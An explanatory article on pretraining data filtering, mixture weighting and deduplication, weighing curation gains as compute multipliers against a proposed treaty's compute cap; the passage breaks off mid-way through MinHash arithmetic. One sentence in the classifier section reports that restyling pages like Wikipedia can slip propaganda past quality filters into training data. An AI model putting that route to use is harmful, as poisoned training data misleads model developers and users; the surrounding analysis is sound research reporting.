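# Pretraining data filtering and mixture weighting as research that advances AI capabilities

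## Web training data, compute caps and the compute multiplier

Pretraining data curation is the choosing, deduplicating and weighting of existing text before a developer trains a language model on it. A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI systems, counts about 0.75 English words per token. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch to improve its predictions. Later stages build on the pretrained model, teaching it to follow instructions or to reason at length.

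Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that copies billions of public web pages roughly every month and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.10 billion pages, or 354.59 tebibytes uncompressed, from a crawl of just over two weeks. Only 479 million of the addresses were new to the crawler, so anyone who combines several months of archives collects many pages more than once. The archives also contain a lot of text that developers wouldn't choose for training, such as navigation menus, spam and product listings.

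Curation turns an archive like this into training text in three steps. A small model called a quality classifier scores each document, and the developer keeps only the high-scoring ones. The retention rate is the share of candidate tokens that this filter keeps. Deduplication removes exact and near-exact copies of pages. Mixture weights set the fraction of the training text that comes from each source or domain, such as code, encyclopaedias or forums. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) divides curation more coarsely into data selection and data mixture, and examines whether each raises the best performance a model can reach (advancement) or only lets it reach the same performance with less data (acceleration).

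### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that goes into training one model. For a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a short rule gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of six. Nearly every parameter sits in a matrix that multiplies the numbers flowing through the model. In the forward pass, which makes the predictions, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass then calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error, and it takes two more products of the same size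 for each matrix. One gives the effect of the matrix's entries on the error. The other gives the effect of the matrix's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own correction. Each product takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass adds four operations to the forward pass's two, for a total of six.

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token closely matches the listed figures for real models. Skywork-13B, a Chinese model from 2023, has 13 billion parameters and trained on 3.2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 1.3 × 10^10 × 3.2 × 10^12 = 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the same value as in Epoch AI's table. For Yi-34B, another 2023 model, the rule gives 6.3 × 10^23, and the table lists 6.1 × 10^23. The rule omits the compute for attention, the operation in which a transformer compares the tokens in a passage with one another. This compute grows with the length of the passage. Relative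 to the rest of the compute, it is about T/8w, where T is the passage length in tokens and w is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). At a width of 8,192, the two are equal only when passages reach about 64,000 tokens, so the omission is small for most pretraining.

In the formula, C does not depend on where the tokens come from, so a model trained on a trillion tokens of raw web pages uses the same C as an identical model trained on a trillion carefully chosen ones. Filtering does not by itself make a training run smaller, because a developer with the budget for a trillion tokens can still train on a trillion better ones. Filtering saves compute when the resulting model matches a score that used to take a larger run.

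### Why proponents of a cap also want limits on research

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability, has drafted a treaty built around one. The draft, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The paper cites estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the prohibition would start a little below the compute used to train open models from 2025.

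The same draft restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. Their reason is that models improve both when developers use more compute and when they use it more efficiently, and a compute cap limits only the first. If the compute needed for a given ability falls, a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. They have three dangers in mind. The first is the steady decline in the compute that a given ability requires, which they put at a factor of three a year on past trends. The second is a sudden drop, such as the one the transformer brought, which by an estimate they cite cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. The third is that approaches to AI outside deep learning might need far less compute from the start. Data curation belongs mostly to the first.

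The draft lets governments change its thresholds, so they could lower the cap as methods improve. But each reduction brings more computers under inspection, and Scher and colleagues expect that if the decline continued, ordinary consumer machines would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines and think it would be wrong to try.

One argument against restricting the research is that a compute cap would already hold back some gains. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho points out that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. He cites an experiment in which a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Under a cap, nobody could legally train at the scale where such improvements matter. Ho adds that this need for large runs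 may apply less to progress from better data. If curation helps small runs at least as much as large ones, a cap does nothing to limit those gains, and the case for restricting the research has to rest on how big they are.

Magic, an AI company, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP, roughly half of what GPT-3 took. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula above. Magic's run would then have used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well under a cap of 10^24, to match a model that needed about 8 × 10^24. The figure is the company's own, and Magic credits algorithmic efficiency in general, so it is unclear how much better data contributed. If the figure holds up, this is the kind of case Scher and colleagues worry about.

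### The compute multiplier

To quantify how much a new data curation method helps, researchers need a measure of model quality and a way to convert it into an equivalent amount of compute.

The natural measure during training is loss, which is the average over a text of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. Held-out loss is the loss on text that the developer kept out of training. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of two bits per token. Loss is smooth, takes little compute to measure, and works well for comparing two model designs on the same text.

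Loss on held-out text from the same dataset is not a valid way to compare datasets. A model trained on weather bulletins will reach a very low loss on held-out weather bulletins, because they all sound alike, but will know almost nothing else. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that easier text yields lower loss whatever its quality. Testing both models on a single fixed text may simply favor the model whose training data was more like that text. Researchers who compare datasets therefore mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Common ones are ARC-Easy (school science questions), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun-like blank in a sentence refers to). Benchmarks have their own problems, but they test every model on the same questions.

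The conversion into compute goes as follows. Take the old data and train many models on it at different budgets, then plot the score against the compute. Do the same with the new data. Pick a score s, and read off how much compute each curve needs to get there. The compute multiplier is the ratio:

M(s) = C_old(s) / C_new(s)

On a chart with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, M(s) appears as the horizontal gap between the two curves at height s. A multiplier of 1 means the new data makes no difference, and a multiplier below 1 means it is worse. Each point on a curve should show the best score achievable with that much compute. Since C = 6ND, a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, so a fair comparison uses the best split for each dataset. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, find this split by varying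 the number of parameters at each compute level. They then find the lowest compute at which the candidate's curve reaches the reference score, and divide the reference compute by it.

The compute multiplier was used in industry before it appeared in the published literature on data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that a multiplier of two lets a developer get 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. James Betker's *Compute Multipliers* (2023) defines compute efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed test loss, and compares a 20% improvement to having 20% more chips. The improvement helps slightly more than the extra chips would, since a cluster that is 20% larger may run only 18% faster because its chips have to wait for one another. Betker also reports that Amodei counted such multipliers among Anthropic's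 most valuable secrets. The published gains may therefore understate what the leading companies already have. Some authors prefer the term compute-equivalent gain, which *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses as a common measure for improvements made after pretraining.

BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), a method from a 2025 paper on matching data to target tasks, ranks web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of tokens. On one large pool of web text, models trained on the BETR selection needed 55% as much compute as models trained on DCLM-Baseline, an earlier filtered dataset, to reach the same average score on ten benchmarks. The compute multiplier M is therefore 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If the law caps training at 10^24 FLOP, a developer who switches from DCLM-Baseline to the BETR selection can stay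 within the cap and match the score that previously took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep the strongest legal model at its previous score, regulators would have to lower the cap to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

That conclusion depends on the multiplier still holding at 10^24 FLOP, and the experiments used far less compute. The curves behind the 1.8 come from 53 models per dataset, trained with between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A separate comparison used models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a seventeenth of the cap. The model trained on the BETR data scored 66.5, against 64.8 for the one trained on DCLM-Baseline.

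### Why the multiplier is not a single number

Betker uses "compute multiplier" only for an improvement that holds across all model scales. Few results on data meet that standard, and the multiplier M depends on at least the test, the amount of compute and the data that the new selection replaces.

The compute multiplier depends on the benchmark used to measure it. When the BETR paper compared its selection with unfiltered text on a second pool, the multiplier averaged 4.7 across ten benchmarks. It was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, 9.5 on PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning), 5.2 on MMLU, 2.8 on WebQuestions and 1.8 on WinoGrande. The paper's explanation is that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is in particular documents, which a filter can find, and least when the skill comes from reading ordinary prose. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Because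 the average depends on which benchmarks are included, it doesn't show that filtering under a compute cap is generally equivalent to a cap 4.7 times as large.

The compute multiplier M can change with the amount of compute because the two curves need not be parallel. For example, the old data might score 40 points at 10^20 FLOP and ten more for every tenfold increase in compute, while the new data scores 45 at 10^20 FLOP. If the new data also gains ten points per tenfold increase, the old data always needs 10^0.5, or 3.2, times as much compute to match it, so M is the same everywhere. If the new data gains only eight points per tenfold increase, it scores 61 at 10^22 FLOP. The old data reaches that score at 10^22.1 FLOP, so M has fallen to 1.26. The curves meet at 10^22.5 FLOP, and the old data is better beyond that.

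There is some evidence that compute multipliers shrink at larger scales. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models look up passages of training text while answering MMLU questions. This technique differs from curation, but the paper measured its benefit in the same way. The multiplier averaged 4.86 over five model sizes, rising at first and then falling to 2.88 at the largest. For data filtering, the BETR experiments suggest that the best retention rate rises with compute, from about 3% of tokens at 10^20 FLOP to about 30% at 10^23. A filter that is right for a small experiment may then be too strict for a large run, so its multiplier at small scale is a poor guide to what a developer would get near a compute cap.

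A compute multiplier depends on the old data used for comparison. If BETR's selection has a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered web text and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline, on the same pool and at the same score, then DCLM-Baseline already had a multiplier of about 2.6 over unfiltered text. Developers stopped training on unfiltered web pages long ago, so the smaller figure is closer to what a new method adds. Adding filters can also hurt. *AutoData* (2026), which has AI agents search for selection recipes, ran two standard filters on a pool that others had already curated well, and held-out loss got worse at every model size tested.

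Converting scores into compute magnifies measurement noise. If a curve climbs ten points per tenfold increase in compute, an error of one point in the score changes the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 26%. Where the curve has flattened to three points per tenfold increase, as it tends to near the top of a test, the same error changes the multiplier by a factor of more than two. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that multipliers based on accuracy fluctuate more than those based on loss, as one would expect. It also projects that FineWeb, a public web dataset, needs about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as FineWeb-Edu, the version filtered for educational value, to reach GPT-3's scores. An error of a point or two could produce a difference nearly that large, so a single comparison at one scale is weak evidence.

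Whether an agreement that caps training compute should also restrict data research depends on whether the gains from curation are large enough at the scale where the cap would bind, and whether they are gains in ability or only in benchmark scores. A single 1.2x gain would barely change what developers could train under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but three successive 1.8x gains would amount to nearly 6x if they fully stacked. It is also unclear how much of the gain is in ability, since BETR selects training text that resembles the benchmarks used to evaluate it, and a model can improve on ten benchmarks without improving much at anything else.

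## Quality classifiers that choose which web pages to train on

A quality classifier has to score every page in a candidate pool, and the largest public pool holds 240 trillion tokens. A large language model could grade pages fairly carefully, but running one over that much text would cost too much. Developers instead collect a few hundred thousand examples of the text they want and train a small, fast model to find similar pages. The examples therefore largely determine what counts as quality. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no settled meaning for pretraining text, and that a set of reference documents is unlikely to cover every kind of page worth keeping.

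### How FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline pick their pages

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) began with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens that they had extracted from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, deduplicated and cleaned with hand-written rules. They drew 460,000 pages at random from one snapshot and had Meta's open model Llama 3 70B grade each from 0 to 5 for educational value. Pages earn points one at a time. A page earns the first if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertisements surround it, the third if it suits classroom use and introduces key concepts, and the fifth if it is outstanding teaching material for schoolchildren. They wrote the prompt around school-level material to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

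A small classifier then learns to reproduce these grades. An embedding model turns each page into a fixed-length list of numbers representing its content, and a linear regression predicts the grade from those numbers. Penedo and colleagues fitted the regression on 410,000 of the graded pages and checked it on the other 50,000, where it had an F1 score of 82% at the threshold they chose. F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that Llama 3 had passed with the share of the pages Llama 3 passed that the classifier finds, so it doesn't measure whether the pages help a model learn. Finally, they scored all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number and kept the pages with 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the total.

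Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), trained their classifier without grading any documents. They used about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of web pages that had already passed rule-based cleaning. The good half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions paired with answers, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier uses fastText, an old and very simple method that assigns a list of numbers to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages the lists over the document, and converts the average into a probability that the document belongs with the good half. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents with the highest probability. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion tokens. That is 1.6% of the original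 240 trillion, rather than 10%, because the cleaning rules and deduplication had already removed most of the pool.

### What the filtering costs

Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's widely used AI chip. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put the same job for a fastText classifier at 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no GPU. Both take little compute compared with a big training run. In the DCLM experiments, a run of 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP took 3,700 H100 hours. At that speed, a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would take about 650,000 hours, so scoring 15 trillion tokens with the FineWeb-Edu classifier would add about 1%.

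Developing a filter takes more compute than running it, because researchers have to train models on each version of the data to see whether it helped. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 test models, using an estimated 80,000 H100 hours in total, or about an eighth of one run at the cap. Their largest test runs each trained a model of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need approval under the draft treaty.

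### A controlled test of filters

Comparisons between published models can't show which filter is better, because the models also differ in size, design and training settings. Li and colleagues built DCLM to hold those things constant. A participant picks one of five scales, selects training text from a fixed pool drawn from Common Crawl, trains a model with the standard code and settings for that scale, and runs it on 53 tests. (A second track also lets participants mix in text from elsewhere.)

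| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Candidate pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10^19 | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10^20 | 740 | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
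| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

The small scales let groups without much hardware take part, but they help only if a filter that does best at 400 million parameters also does best at 7 billion. Li and colleagues compared ten curation methods across scales. Scores at the three smaller scales had correlations of 0.84, 0.96 and 0.98 with scores at 7B-1x, and the correlation rose with scale. The researchers could not train models beyond 7 billion parameters, and they say they could not properly explore how much results vary from run to run.

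DataComp-LM reports 416 baseline experiments. Its main measure is CORE, an average over 22 of its tests, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. At the 1B scale, models trained on text filtered only by cleaning rules scored 27.5. Keeping the pages ranked highest by PageRank, which is based on links between pages, lowered the score to 26.1. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6, and keeping text that was easy to predict for a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and research papers gave 29.0. The fastText classifier scored highest, at 30.2, although it is among the simplest of the model-based methods.

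The choice of good examples mattered more than the type of classifier. At 7B-1x, a fastText classifier with the OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive examples reached a CORE score of 41.0. With Wikipedia as the good examples, the score was 35.7, and with a mix like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 (Wikipedia, books and popular web pages), it was 37.5. Loosening the first classifier's filter from the top 10% of documents to the top 15% and 20% lowered its score to 39.8 and 38.7. MMLU barely separates the filters at this scale, since the same runs scored between 24% and 29% and guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues report that with twice the training tokens, MMLU accuracy at 7B ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filtering model.

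They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited value in identifying good training data. That fits the finding that Wikipedia made a worse set of examples than Reddit, though most people would call it better written. People judge whether a page is accurate and well written, but pretraining may depend more on whether it spells out the steps of an explanation, as many pages on a forum for beginners do.

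In Li and colleagues' own tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8 on MMLU and 48.9 on CORE, while one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3 and 41.9. *OLMoE* (2024) notes that the DCLM team built its dataset through a series of experiments aimed at MMLU and other test scores, which may explain some of the lead.

### What FineWeb-Edu gained and lost

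Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with unfiltered FineWeb by training 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens of each. FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU scores from 33% to 37% and ARC scores from 46% to 57%. These scores aren't comparable with the DCLM team's, which came from different evaluation software. In earlier runs of 28 billion tokens, they had tried several filter thresholds and found that stricter filtering helped on knowledge tests but hurt on others such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They chose a threshold of 3 as the best compromise.

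Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The last column below is for Ultra-FineWeb, which they selected from the same 15 trillion tokens.

| Test (accuracy, %) | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ultra-FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 59.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 22.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
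| CommonSenseQA | 34.3 | 31.5 | 36.5 |
| HellaSwag | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| PIQA | 73.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 39.0 | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| WinoGrande | 55.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Average | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

FineWeb-Edu raised the average by 2.3 points, almost entirely because of gains on the two ARC sets. The average gain across the other seven tests was 0.05 points, because losses on CommonSenseQA, PIQA, Social IQA and HellaSwag nearly offset the improvements on MMLU and OpenBookQA. The losses are small, and some may be noise. The results also depend on the amount of training. Wang and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu did better than plain FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but plain FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande after 380 billion.

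The best threshold also varies with the text. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) adapted the FineWeb-Edu method for German in *From Data to Device*. They had a language model grade 1.4 million documents, then trained 2.7-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens at each threshold. A minimum grade of 1 did no better than no minimum. A minimum of 2 gave a clear improvement and 3 gave no further improvement, so they used 2, which kept more text.

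Penedo and colleagues come close to measuring a compute multiplier in one comparison. Their FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the same model trained on Matrix, another public web dataset, needed about 300 billion. Compute is proportional to tokens at a fixed model size, so the multiplier is about 8. That is probably too high as a general figure. Training a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens uses about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the ratio that DCLM treats as near-optimal, and a larger model might have reached the same score on Matrix with less compute. Models trained on educational text also do well on MMLU, and the projected multiplier over plain FineWeb was much smaller.

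### The comparison with Llama 3 8B

Li and colleagues' best-known claim is that their final model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less training compute. The ratio follows from C = 6ND. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while the DCLM model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, using 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The ratio isn't a clean measure of curation, so 6.6 isn't necessarily the compute multiplier of the DCLM filter.

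The DCLM model was trained on DCLM-Baseline plus StarCoder, a collection of source code, and ProofPile2, a collection of mathematical text. Its creators then ran two separate final phases, of 200 and 270 billion tokens, on a mix that was 30% mathematics, with the rest from a stricter version of the filter, and averaged the two resulting models into one. Those steps would probably have helped a model trained on other web text as well. The definition of a multiplier also requires the two models to reach the same score, but the DCLM model scored 63.7 on MMLU against Llama's 66.2, and 45.4 against 46.3 on the average of all 53 tests.

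Meta did not publish Llama 3's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much curation the "old data" in this comparison had already received. Llama 3 8B was also trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, almost a hundred times the near-optimal ratio. A developer may train a small model this long to get one that takes little compute to run, but doing so uses training compute inefficiently. Part of the 6.6 therefore comes from how Meta divided its compute between parameters and tokens.

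The DCLM team's comparison with Llama 2 7B is simpler because the DCLM-Baseline model used there was trained without added code or mathematics. It used about a seventh of the compute and beat Llama 2 by five points on MMLU. But Llama 2 led by 34.1 to 31.8 on the average of all 53 tests, so the sevenfold difference in compute describes the gain only on MMLU. The BETR comparison with DCLM-Baseline is cleaner because only the data differed.

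### Combining classifiers

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both aim for quality but keep mostly different pages. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran both over one Common Crawl snapshot in *Nemotron-CC*, which describes a dataset from Nvidia. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10% passed both, while 35% passed only FineWeb-Edu and 54% passed only DCLM. A developer who relies on one classifier discards a lot of text the other would keep, which matters when a long training run needs trillions of tokens.

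Su and colleagues therefore combined three classifiers. Two were regressions like FineWeb-Edu's, trained on grades from different language models, and the third was DCLM's fastText classifier. Each classifier sorted all documents into 20 equal buckets, and each document received the highest bucket number any of them gave it. The top bucket held 12.6% of the tokens. It would have held about 5% if the classifiers had agreed perfectly and about 15% if they had never agreed, so they agreed very little about the best pages.

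They then measured each bucket's quality by training a model on it, rather than relying on the score. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% of the way through training and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from the bucket being tested. The model's average score on nine tests determined which of five quality levels the bucket belonged to.

The main benefit of combining the classifiers was more text. On a sample of 13 snapshots, the combined filter labelled 25% of the tokens as high quality, compared with 8 to 14% for any single classifier. The effect on scores was slight. Models with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens averaged 59.4 on nine tests with the combined filter, 59.0 with FineWeb-Edu's and 58.4 with DCLM's. The lead over DCLM comes from a single test, Social IQA. The DCLM model scored 33.9 on it, while most of the others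 scored about 46. The test has three answer options, so 33.9 is about what guessing would give, and it looks more like a glitch than an effect of the filter. If the DCLM model had scored 46 on that test, its average would have been about 59.7, slightly above the combined filter's.

Nemotron-CC's gain of 5.6 points on MMLU over DCLM can't be attributed to filtering alone, because the 1.1-trillion-token subset that produced it includes 0.5 trillion tokens that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages or turning them into questions and answers. The full dataset, which also includes rephrased text, scored about the same as DCLM (53.0 against 53.4) with four times as much unique original text.

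### Classifiers trained on measured improvement

If neither human judgment nor a language model's grades reliably identify useful text, researchers can measure usefulness directly. To choose examples for their classifier, Wang and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model that had nearly finished training and trained it on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from a candidate set such as textbooks, instruction data or highly graded web pages. If the model's scores improved more than they did with its usual data, they added the candidate set to the positive examples. One such test takes about 110 H100 hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. A fastText classifier trained on 600,000 documents then selected about 1 trillion English tokens from FineWeb.

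As the earlier table shows, Ultra-FineWeb kept the gains on school-type questions and undid most of the losses on everyday reasoning. Its advantage over FineWeb-Edu shrank in a more realistic mix of 60% English, 30% Chinese and 10% code. There, its English average was 44.3 against FineWeb-Edu's 43.7, and its scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande were lower than plain FineWeb's. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only pages that several classifiers accepted, the reverse of Nvidia's approach. The average rose to 46.3 and ARC-Challenge to 38.3, but PIQA and HellaSwag dropped below their plain FineWeb levels. As with FineWeb-Edu, stricter selection raised exam scores but lowered scores on everyday reasoning.

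Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, went further and dispensed with examples altogether. Their filter is a transformer with 50 million parameters that learns from its effect on another model's training. It gives each text in a batch a score s, and the scores become weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

A second model, with 400 million parameters, takes two training steps in which each text i is weighted by w_i. The researchers then measure that model's loss on held-out text and backpropagate through both steps to calculate how a small change in each score would have changed the loss. They update the filter's parameters to lower this loss. Over many repetitions, the filter learns to give higher scores to texts that help the model learn quickly. After training, the filter drops the lowest-scoring share of each batch. It gave low scores to texts with broken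 character encodings, scanning errors or irrelevant content, which people would also call bad data. The training signal contains no benchmark questions, so the filter is less likely to fit particular tests than one chosen by MMLU scores.

Calian and colleagues measured the clearest compute saving of any of these groups. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered text and counted how many steps the filtered run needed to match the final score of the unfiltered one. The best result was a saving of 46.6% after counting the compute used for scoring, which is a compute multiplier of about 1.9. It came from one of the two datasets with little prior cleaning. On C4, an older web dataset that had already been filtered with strict rules, the gain was minor, and on some tests the filtered run never reached the unfiltered score. The 46.6% also excludes the compute needed to train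 the filter, which is 58.4% of that for a 1-billion-parameter run. A developer who trained only one model of that size would use more compute overall, but the same filter can serve many runs, including much larger ones.

Developers of complete models also use measured gains to assemble mixes by hand. After the main pretraining, the model in *Olmo 3* (2025) trains on a further 100 billion tokens from a new pool of 2.2 trillion. Researchers first tested datasets separately for gains in particular capabilities, then tested whole mixes, including how each mix performed after instruction training. The team used a new decontamination method to remove evaluation data from the mix, which contains some synthetic mathematics.

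### What the filters leave out

Penedo and colleagues measured how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predict text from many sources. They used perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb lowered perplexity on research papers from 32.3 to 23.4 and on Wikipedia articles about mathematics from 12.7 to 9.9. It raised perplexity on Reddit posts, the most conversational text in the set, from 23.8 to 29.9, on Wikipedia articles about arts and entertainment from 13.7 to 19.0, and on those about sport from 11.3 to 14.7. The arts and sport articles are full of names and dates that schoolbooks don't contain, so a model trained on filtered text probably knows fewer such facts, though perplexity doesn't test that directly.

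The largest losses were on tweets. Perplexity rose from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English, and from 99 to 192 on the comparison set of tweets in white-aligned English. Even without the filter, the model predicted African American English much worse, and filtering widened the gap, but most of the increase seems to come from removing informal writing in general.

The educational classifier doesn't seem to discard source code, since the FineWeb-Edu model predicted it slightly better than the FineWeb model did (5.2 against 5.6, where lower is better). But an earlier cleaning rule, which FineWeb took from C4, does remove code by dropping any document that contains a curly bracket, a character common in most popular programming languages. Penedo and colleagues warn that their dataset probably has little code and advise developers to add it from elsewhere. Li and colleagues say much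 the same about DCLM-Baseline, whose models lag on code and mathematics.

Classifiers also respond to a page's style and length. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough to get it past the filter, so someone could use this trick to get propaganda into training data. Wang and colleagues found that the pages in FineWeb-Edu were longer on average than those in FineWeb, and they suspect that language models give short texts low grades, which the classifier learns to copy.

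For languages with less text on the web, a strict filter can leave too little to train on. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes 1-billion-parameter models trained on 103 billion tokens of filtered text. In most languages, training used each token at most twice, but in Arabic, keeping only 10% of the text left so little that the researchers had to repeat the filtered text ten times.

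## Removing duplicate and near-duplicate text

A quality classifier scores each page on its own, so when 500 websites carry the same good article, it keeps all 500 copies. Finding duplicates requires comparing pages with one another. Duplicates arise when the crawler collects a page more than once, when newspapers carry the same agency story, and when shops fill thousands of pages from one template. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding decoration 61,036 times in C4, although C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs.

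### Exact matches

The method that takes the least compute uses a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same short number. The developer hashes every document and keeps only one document per number. This misses pages that differ only by a date and long passages shared by otherwise different pages.

To find shared passages, Lee and colleagues joined the dataset into one string and built a suffix array, a list of every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of a passage sit next to each other in the list, so one pass through it finds all the repeats. When two documents shared a passage of 50 tokens or more, the researchers cut it from one of them. This removed 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

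### MinHash and its arithmetic

Near-copies need a measure of similarity. The usual one is the Jaccard similarity J, which treats each page as a set of short word sequences, typically five words long, and divides the number of sequences that two pages share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A page of 104 words contains 100 five-word sequences. If a travel site makes a second page by changing two words that are far apart, each change alters five sequences. The two pages then share 90 of their 110 distinct sequences, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.82.

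Nobody can compute J for every pair in a web crawl, since a billion pages make 5 × 10^17 pairs. MinHash estimates it from a short signature for each page. A hash function gives every sequence in the page a number, and the developer keeps only the smallest. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number is J, because the function in effect picks one sequence at random from all those in either page, and the numbers agree only if both pages contain it. Repeating this with many hash functions gives the signature. The developer splits it into b bands of r numbers each and treats two pages as duplicates if all r numbers agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability J^r, and all b bands disagree with probability (1 − J^r)^b, so the probability of a match is:

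P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

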